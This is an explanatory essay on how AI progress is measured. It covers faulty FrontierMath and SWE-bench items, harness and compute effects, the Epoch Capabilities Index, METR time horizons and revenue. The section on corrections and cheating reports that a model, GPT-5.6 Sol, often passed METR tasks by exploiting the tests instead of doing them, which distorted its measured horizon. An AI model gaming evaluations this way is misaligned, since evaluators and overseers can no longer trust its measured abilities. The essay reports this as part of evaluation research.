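In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. In Tier 4, it had repaired 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 were private. If all 19 faulty problems were in the private set and no model could have scored on them, the highest possible score on the old version was 29 out of 48, or about 60%. GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% would then be about two-thirds of the maximum, and the faults may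 have caused part of the apparent slowdown.

On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 78%, according to a secondary leaderboard that Digital Applied cites. The correction could account for nearly all of its gain over the old score. The model had solved 19 of the old problems, and if it also solved the 12 repaired ones, it would have 31 out of 41, or 76%. Weaker models gained less because they still couldn't solve the repaired problems. GPT-5 Pro went from 13% to 19.5%, even with the larger token budget. Because the gain varies by model, old scores can't be converted to new ones by adding a constant.

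Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected set that month. A chart that joined the two versions would show the record rising from 40% in April to 88% in June. On the corrected problems alone, Claude Fable 5 scored only about 10 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. The models ranked in much the same order on both versions, so the errors had little effect on anyone who had used the old scores only for ranking.

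In September GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%). QbitAI reports that it later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of the month. A forecaster could now say that the best systems solve very hard problems with checkable answers, but could no longer use Tier 4 to measure their further progress. Tier 4 can still measure the progress of systems behind the frontier, such as Mistral Large 4 (26.8%) and Grok 4.7 (17.1%).

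A model can also score 98% on a benchmark while more than 2% of mathematics is still beyond it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%.

### Faulty and memorised items in SWE-bench

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a public software project, asks it to repair the code, and runs the project's tests to check the repair. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 such problems that human reviewers checked. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

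The 59.4% figure is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which were those that models often failed. Tests that reject good answers are most likely to turn up there. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is faulty. The share with tests that reject good answers is probably not much higher, because models regularly pass the other 362 problems. Tests so loose that they accept bad code would mostly be among the problems that models pass, which OpenAI didn't audit.

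If the tests for the 82 problems rejected every honest solution, the highest honest score would be about 84%. A model can still pass a test that is too narrow by happening to write the exact form it requires, or by having memorized the original fix. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than the limits of the models.

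OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, estimated that about 30% of 731 tasks were faulty. Those tasks make up the whole public set, so the estimate can describe that set, whereas the 59.4% figure can't describe SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 30% estimate doesn't cover SWE-bench Pro's private tasks.

Evaluators can look for contamination by writing new items of the same kind and checking whether scores fall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Memorisation would explain the drop, but so would harder new items. Giving both versions to people, or to models trained before the old flaws became public, would help separate the two explanations.

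### Harnesses and scoring rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of how much the harness can affect a score. It puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scored the best model at 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July. On 3 September it scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using its standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and at 99.9% using a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

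OpenAI gives only the 99.9% in its announcement. That figure is useful for knowing what the model can do with its developer's own tools. The standard score is the right one for the trend since July. It implies a rise of 32 points, and using the 99.9% instead would more than double that rise.

The scoring rule can also change the shape of a trend. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right. Binary scoring gives a point only if every step is right, while partial scoring gives credit for each correct step.

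| Chance of getting each step right | Average partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Whether an improvement looks like saturation or a leap depends on whether the benchmark uses binary or partial scores. The choice matters for OSWorld 2.0, for example, which tests whether models can operate a computer to complete tasks with many steps. Binary scores are better for judging whether a model can do the job unaided, but partial scores can reveal progress while the binary score is still zero.

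### Inference compute

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much scores depend on inference compute. The main experiment ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in the same harness, with five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. The model received feedback on whether each submission was right in only one of the conditions. The token limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million per attempt, and a model could submit up to 999 answers.

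| Benchmark | Usual token limit (upper end) | Limit in the experiment | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

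The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, so its size is very uncertain. The small gain on SWE-bench Pro may be due more to the benchmark than to inference compute. The six models averaged 67%, close to the maximum possible score of 70% if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. However, McFadyen and colleagues used a subset of 100 tasks, which may have a different share of faulty tasks.

Scores also depended on the number of submissions. The best result was 6 points higher than the first submission on FrontierMath and 17 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task with a right-or-wrong answer as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model couldn't identify which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, but it is closer to how people use a model when they can't check its answers.

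The most important finding for a forecaster is that newer models usually made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A low fixed budget can therefore understate both a model's capability and the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range. They tried only one fairly simple harness, so models might score higher with other harnesses at the same budget.

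### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks, using the scores of the top five models on each. Their index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. When the top five are close together relative to the error, *S* is near 1. It was at least 0.7, which they class as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share of saturated benchmarks was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

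The count of 29 depends heavily on how the error is calculated. The calculation replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. This keeps a few very large tests from dominating the results, but it also makes models look harder to distinguish than they are. When the actual number of questions was used, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the overall order of the benchmarks changed little.

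They also found that private test sets didn't slow saturation, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to rule out a benefit. Privacy also still helps against contamination. Larger tests were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller error. The advice to write larger tests still holds, because more questions separate models better.

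The index can also miss saturation at the top of the scale. At the end of September 2026, the five best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 were 100%, 97.6%, 95%, 90% and 87.8%. With 41 problems, *S* is about 0.41, a moderate value, or less than 0.01 if calculated with the ordinary standard error. The fifth model is distinguishable from the first, but the first can't score any higher. Users therefore need to check how much room is left for improvement separately from how close together the leading scores are.

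### The case for single benchmarks

A single benchmark is easier to check than a combination of many, though combining them might cancel out some of these faults. Epoch AI could find the errors in FrontierMath because each point in the score came from a particular problem with a particular answer. Readers who doubt that the problems are hard can also look at the public ones.

Averages hide differences that matter for some decisions. On Epoch AI's combined index, Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that the order reverses on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra scores 164. The overall figure would mislead a company choosing a model to write code.

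A well-chosen benchmark can also isolate one question. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives the example of EBR-bench, which tests whether a model learns from experience by having it play a long board game repeatedly. So far models have played reasonably well but have improved little, if at all, from one game to the next. Learning from experience matters for safety because tests before release can't set an upper limit on the abilities of a system that keeps learning after release. If models began to learn this way, an average over dozens of benchmarks would barely show it.

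A benchmark score can mislead when it is used to judge a different ability. When OpenAI's o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024, even the benchmark's lead mathematician expected it to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that once people could use o3-mini, a related model, it scored 32% on FrontierMath with a Python tool but was nowhere near gold-medal standard on Olympiad problems.

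Good benchmarks are also getting harder to make. In a May 2026 newsletter summarised in *AI in math*, Epoch AI argues that new reasoning benchmarks cannot have all four of these features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. FrontierMath Erdős lacks the last, since nobody has solved its problems. It is still easy to grade because it requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

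### A checklist for adopting and retiring a benchmark

Before adopting a benchmark:

- Write down the question it should answer and the score that would change a decision.
- Ask experts to check a random sample of items, including ones that models already solve, and lower the maximum score by the share that turn out to be unsolvable.
- Run a weak, a middling and a leading model. If two of them score near zero, or the leader is already close to the corrected maximum, look for another test.
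- Calculate the smallest difference that the number of items can detect.
- Find out who has seen the private items, and reserve some that no developer has seen.
- Fix the version, harness, token or money budget, number of submissions and scoring rule, and publish them with every score.

Once it is in use:

- Rerun a few older models whenever any of those conditions changes.
- Audit the remaining failures when progress stalls, and audit some successes as well.
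- Stop using it to track the frontier when the best score is within about two standard errors of the corrected maximum, or when scores fall sharply on new items of equal difficulty.
- Start the successor before that point, and run both on the same models for a while.
- Keep the old test for weaker systems and for fixed thresholds that are well below its maximum.

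## Measuring capability with combined scores and task-length horizons

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in fourteen months, too short a time to establish a long trend. Two other series cover longer periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and METR's time horizons express the length of a task as the time a skilled human needs to complete it.

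### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. A mark of 60% on a hard paper may show more ability than 80% on an easy one, but pupils who sat both papers reveal how much harder one is than the other. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods for human tests, estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole benchmarks:

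$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because the score then climbs from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

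Turning the equation round gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}}$$

Suppose *α* is 1, model X scores 27% and model Y scores 88%. X is then 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and Y is 2 units above it, so they are 3 units apart. If *α* were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Suppose Y also takes a harder benchmark, again with a slope of 1, and scores 12%. Y's capability is then 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, so the benchmark is 4 units harder than the easier one. If model Z scores 50% on the harder benchmark, it is 2 units ahead of Y and 5 ahead of X, although X and Z have never taken the same test.

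In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and the scores contain errors. Ho and colleagues therefore used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Even so, the scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven benchmarks per model.

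The equation does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

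*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, explains that Epoch AI's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Ratios on such a scale mean nothing, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI also rescales benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

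### What one number leaves out

The index predicts benchmark scores fairly well. The average *R*² (the share of variation in scores that the predictions explain) is 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 for those with more than 25. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", which is strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

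The choice of benchmarks determines how much each skill counts in the index. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without any new data. Faulty questions also affect the index, as do inconsistent harnesses, because many of its scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways.

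Unequal slopes also make the index differ from a simple average. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, notes that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on questions with different slopes.

The data may also be too limited to support so many estimates. An AI benchmark may test only a few dozen models on thousands of questions, whereas an exam may test thousands of candidates on a few dozen. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the estimates. They simulated results based on six real benchmarks, so that they knew the true abilities, and tried four estimation tools under 18,000 sets of conditions. Classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and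 question estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) illustrates the danger of estimating a separate slope for each question from too few models. The study had 15 models, while at least 200 test-takers are usually recommended. When the researchers tried to estimate the slopes, the calculation did not converge, and it produced abilities from −15.9 to +11.1. A simpler version with one slope for all questions did converge.

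Both studies analysed individual questions, so their results don't show that Epoch AI's index is unreliable. The index uses benchmark averages, which contain less random noise. But 179 models is a small sample, and forecasters care most about the newest models, whose capability is often the hardest to estimate. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that precision dropped substantially at the level of the strongest models. Ho and colleagues also report that few models score well on the newest benchmarks, so estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty are uncertain and probably too high.

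### Growth of the index

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If the anchor at 130 is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of their units is worth about 24 points on the published index, and their estimate is about 13 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives about 15 points a year after April 2024, using data to December 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

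| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The values shift by up to a point between editions of Epoch AI's tables, and some editions give Astra 166. A straight line from GPT-5 at 13 points a year would have reached about 164 by September 2026, with an uncertainty interval of 162 to 167. The forecast held for its first year, though a year is an easy test for a straight line. Ho and colleagues calculate that an earlier line, fitted in September 2024, would have been a little too low over the next twelve months, probably because developers then adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

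Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could be used to detect a sudden acceleration, such as might follow if AI systems took over AI research. They generated artificial benchmark results in which progress doubled in speed at a known date, then fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint estimated from the data. When all models accelerated and the noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

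The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and series length. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method never missed it, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

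### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's version of the time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person from a few seconds to many hours. It has skilled people attempt the tasks and times the successful attempts. When several people succeed, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

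The model then attempts the same tasks, usually several times each, with tools for running code. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. For a model with a horizon of two hours and an illustrative *β* of 0.7, the curve gives these rates:

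| Human time for the task | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model may take much less time. A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail tasks that a person finishes in under two hours. This model's horizon at an 80% success rate is only 30 minutes, which means it would fail one in five half-hour tasks.

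The curve has nearly the same form as Epoch AI's equation, with log₂ *h* in place of capability and log₂ *t* in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI has to infer it from the models' scores. METR's unit, the minute, also has a natural zero and a meaning outside the test.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which moved the series to a new set of tasks, reports a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The growth rates it reports differ by period. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a slower growth rate for METR's 80% horizon than METR's fastest figure. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a similar result.

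| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, whole series from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2x |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 4–4.5 months | 6.3–8x |

A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates it uses. If the horizon started at 12 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and doubled every 89 days, in two years it would reach tasks that take a person about 88 working weeks. With a doubling time of four months, it would reach about 19 weeks.

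### Corrections, long tasks and cheating

In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and made a correction that lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's, for example, fell from 320 minutes in the January table to 293 in later figures. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. The trend changes even less. If the whole cut fell on the last point of a two-year series, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

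A shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR regards estimates above about 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and reported the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its 50% point depends on how the curve continues beyond them. If a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is 32 hours when *β* is 0.7 but only 16 hours when *β* is 1.4, and there may be too few longer tasks to show which value is right.

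How evaluators score cheating can change the result even more. A model cheats when it passes by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, with longer horizons when METR scores the runs in which the model cheated more leniently. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings or some 18 months of progress at the recent rate. METR doesn't consider any of these values robust, so a forecaster can't use them to tell whether the trend has continued. The gap does show that the model cheated often enough to affect the measurement, which is useful to know for safety.

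### How the index and the horizon are related

The two measures agree closely about which models are better. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both an index value and a time horizon, used about 60% of them to fit a line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the rest. The *R*² was 0.85. When they used single benchmarks instead of the index, the median was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and such a small sample can easily produce a close fit by chance. The fitted line is

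$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The line gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, reasonably close to METR's 214 minutes. The horizon doubles with each extra 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the published index, so if the index grows steadily, the horizon grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues used the line to extend their forecast to October 2028, when the trend would give a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks).

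The same history therefore looks like a straight line when plotted with the index and an ever steeper curve when plotted with the horizon. Readers who see only one of these charts may disagree about whether progress is steady or accelerating.

### The missing y-axis

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that neither chart can show whether progress is steady or accelerating. That would require an interval scale of capability, and Lewis thinks none exists. Both measures can put models in roughly the right order, but the size of the gaps between models depends on assumptions.

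The index uses a logistic function to convert benchmark scores into units of capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as 2 units, and so does a rise from 88% to 98%. If the score rose with capability in a straight line, the first rise would count for nearly four times as much as the second. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve, with an *R*² of 0.868 against 0.864.

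Lewis accepts that this choice mostly affects fine detail, such as the gap between two neighbouring models. The slopes are a deeper problem because they change what a unit of capability means from one benchmark to another. One unit multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but by about 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. Even equal slopes would only give a proper scale of success at answering benchmark questions, and the relation between that success and skill at mathematics or programming could be almost any increasing function.

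Some differences between scores on the index also surprised its makers. Ho and colleagues estimate that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people were less impressed by the later jump. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the scores for early models unreliable. Lewis thinks the difference needs no explanation because the size of the jumps comes from the statistical model used to analyze the data.

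METR's minutes avoid this difficulty, but Lewis argues that they are not proportional to capability either. A model's horizon grows roughly exponentially with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes, and doubles with about every 6 percentage points. So if raw scores rise by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially over time. Lewis suggests that this is because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. The time also depends on the person. On tasks taken from the maintenance of METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired. Using the engineers' times would have made these tasks, and any horizon based on them, about a tenth as long, even though the models were the same.

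Lewis's most striking example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, with 719. If minutes were proportional to capability, this 426-minute increase would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. He grants that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, that the uncertainty at that length is large, and that on the 80% horizon the step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But something similar happens with any exponential series, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Measured in doublings, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is about 1.3, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which seems far more reasonable.

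Lewis is right that minutes are not units of general capability, but as he acknowledges, METR has repeatedly warned against broad readings of its results. One reader replied that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. The horizon is still useful to an employer who wants to know whether an AI system can take over an eight-hour job. Hours matter for that purpose, so the step from 293 to 719 minutes is large. The kind of task METR sets limits this use, since most jobs are less tidy than a self-contained programming problem with a clear test of success.

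Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress because people care directly about money and employment. Another forum post, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs from old and new models side by side. Extrapolation is difficult with both approaches. The reader who agreed with Lewis also remarked that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

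### The dispute over 2024

Both measures appear to have sped up in 2024. The best fit to Ho and colleagues' data has a break in April, when growth rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just short of the doubling their detection method required. Epoch AI's later analysis found a similar increase of about 90%. Kwa and colleagues saw signs that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to four, which would make its growth 1.75 times as fast. The two measures are built from different tests and seem to confirm each other. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, though the break in the index came several months before those models spread.

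Lewis's alternative explanation is that both measures share a fault. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were producing models that were especially good at these tasks. The index would then have given more weight to the new models' strengths and risen faster than their general ability.

Lewis finds some support for this in the slopes. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones, or about twice as high without the penalty that Epoch AI uses to limit extreme values. Higher slopes alone don't necessarily distort the index, because the equation includes a slope for each benchmark and can allow for the difference. But the equation can separate steeper benchmarks from faster progress only if every benchmark follows the same logistic shape and measures the same underlying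 ability, and he doubts both assumptions.

METR's task set also combines different collections. The shortest quarter or so consists mostly of single actions in software work, which METR calls SWAA, and most of the rest are longer tasks from HCAST. A long task resembles a chain of short ones, and success on a chain is more sensitive to small improvements, as with binary scoring of a ten-step task. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models moved on from the short tasks to the long ones. The acceleration in raw scores does begin at about 25%, where the two collections meet.

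The join also seems to affect individual results. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%, even though its results had improved. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve flatter. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in other data and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark that tests machine learning on unusual problems. Lewis notes that WeirdML has a low slope and that most of the mathematics benchmarks are recent, which fits his account. The results would equally fit a real acceleration concentrated in mathematics and software.

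Ho and colleagues' simulations don't show which of these explanations is right, because they generated the artificial scores from the same equation that they later fitted to them. The simulations show that the method can find an acceleration if its assumptions hold, but Lewis disputes those assumptions. He calls his own analysis "far from conclusive". His results are also consistent with benchmarks having become steeper and the index having correctly allowed for it. Older benchmarks may also have low slopes only because most of the data come from recent models, which score close to the maximum on them. Lewis did not refit the index on earlier and later benchmarks separately.

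Running models from 2022 and 2023 on the newer benchmarks could help, as could recalculating METR's trend on the longer tasks alone. Kwa and colleagues reported a steeper trend when they used only HCAST tasks, as Lewis would expect. But early models fail nearly all of those tasks, so there are few data points from before 2024 for checking whether the trend bends.

The evidence for the current rate is better than the evidence that the rate doubled. A forecaster projecting the index into 2027 can use the data since 2024 and set the dispute aside, because the index has risen fairly steadily over those two years, by roughly 14 or 15 points a year. The dispute matters much more to someone who cites 2024 as proof that AI progress can suddenly double in speed.

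### When the choice of metric reverses the conclusion

Even with perfect data, two sensible measures can give opposite answers. Fogelson and colleagues ask whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the leaders. Both groups benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only the leaders also spend exponentially more on training. The gap closes if

$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\big[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for all } b > a > 1$$

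where *P* is performance as a function of effective compute, *C*₀ is the effective compute that both start with, and *b* and *a* are the yearly growth factors of the leader and the follower. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark percentage, because both sides end up close to the same limit. On a measure without one, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. (The proof of this part assumes fairly regular growth.)

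Suppose the leading model and a cheaper one both start with an error rate of 20% per step. The leading model's error rate halves every year, and the cheaper model's halves every two years.

| Year | Leader's error rate | Cheaper model's error rate | Gap in accuracy, in points | Leader's 50% horizon, in steps | Cheaper model's 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
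| 2 | 5% | 10% | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 5% | 3.75 | 55 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.2 | 221 | 27 |

The last two columns show how many steps in a row each model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake. After the second year, the cheaper model gets closer to the leading model in accuracy but falls further behind in the length of task it can manage. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible, so the cheaper model will soon be nearly as good for that engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job, and so will keep paying for the leading model.

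Like task length, Epoch AI's index has no upper limit, because it rises with the logarithm of training compute, which has none either. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a developer that increased its compute fivefold every year would pull ahead of a rival with the same methods and a fixed amount of compute by about 0.27 units a year, or 6 points on the published index. The gap on the index would keep growing even though the gap on every benchmark in it would eventually disappear.

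As with compute thresholds, the right measure for a government depends on whether the harm requires a fixed level of skill or a lead over everyone else. Writing working malicious software may require only a fixed level of skill, for instance, while an attacker who has to outdo a defender's AI may need a lead. If a fixed level is enough, regulators will need rules that bind many small developers, or controls on the hardware. If a lead is necessary, they will need to supervise only a few rich companies.

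Measures of misbehaviour have the same problem. The share of tests in which a model misbehaves must lie between 0% and 100%, but the harm from each incident may grow as models become more capable. If the share falls from 2% to 1% while the average harm per incident triples, expected harm rises by half.

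## Measuring use: revenue, users and tokens

Lewis considered economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress because people care directly about money. Buyers also have a reason to judge models well. A company that pays for a model can try it on its own tasks, which no developer has seen in advance, and switch to a rival if the model disappoints. Revenue has no maximum score, and a dollar is the same amount at every level of revenue. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026), Roytburg reports that Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, regards OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales as "real economic activity" because consumers and businesses are paying for access to the models.

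A payment is only a lower limit on what the buyer expects to gain. Someone who would pay $500 a month for a $20 subscription adds only $20 a month to revenue.

### What else revenue reflects

Revenue is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{paying customers} \times \text{use per customer} \times \text{price per unit of use}$$

A developer that halves its prices and sells 50% more loses a quarter of its revenue, even though people are using its models more. Distribution also matters, since a model bundled with office software will reach customers who never compared it with alternatives. Some demand may also depend on subsidy. If a developer spends $2 on computing for every $1 of sales, its investors are paying for part of what customers use, and customers may use less once prices have to cover costs.

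AI companies also buy from and invest in one another, which Luria calls "circular activity". Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents chips to it, so money that Amazon invests can return as cloud sales even if no outside customer buys anything. But Luria does not think the big technology companies supply a disproportionate share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

### Run rates and booked revenue

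Booked revenue is what a company enters in its accounts for the services it delivered in a period. A run rate is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. Suppose a company sells $1 billion in January and its sales grow 10% a month. By December it sells $2.85 billion a month, so its run rate is $34 billion, but it has booked only $21 billion for the year. Annual recurring revenue is similar to a run rate but is supposed to count only subscriptions and other repeat business.

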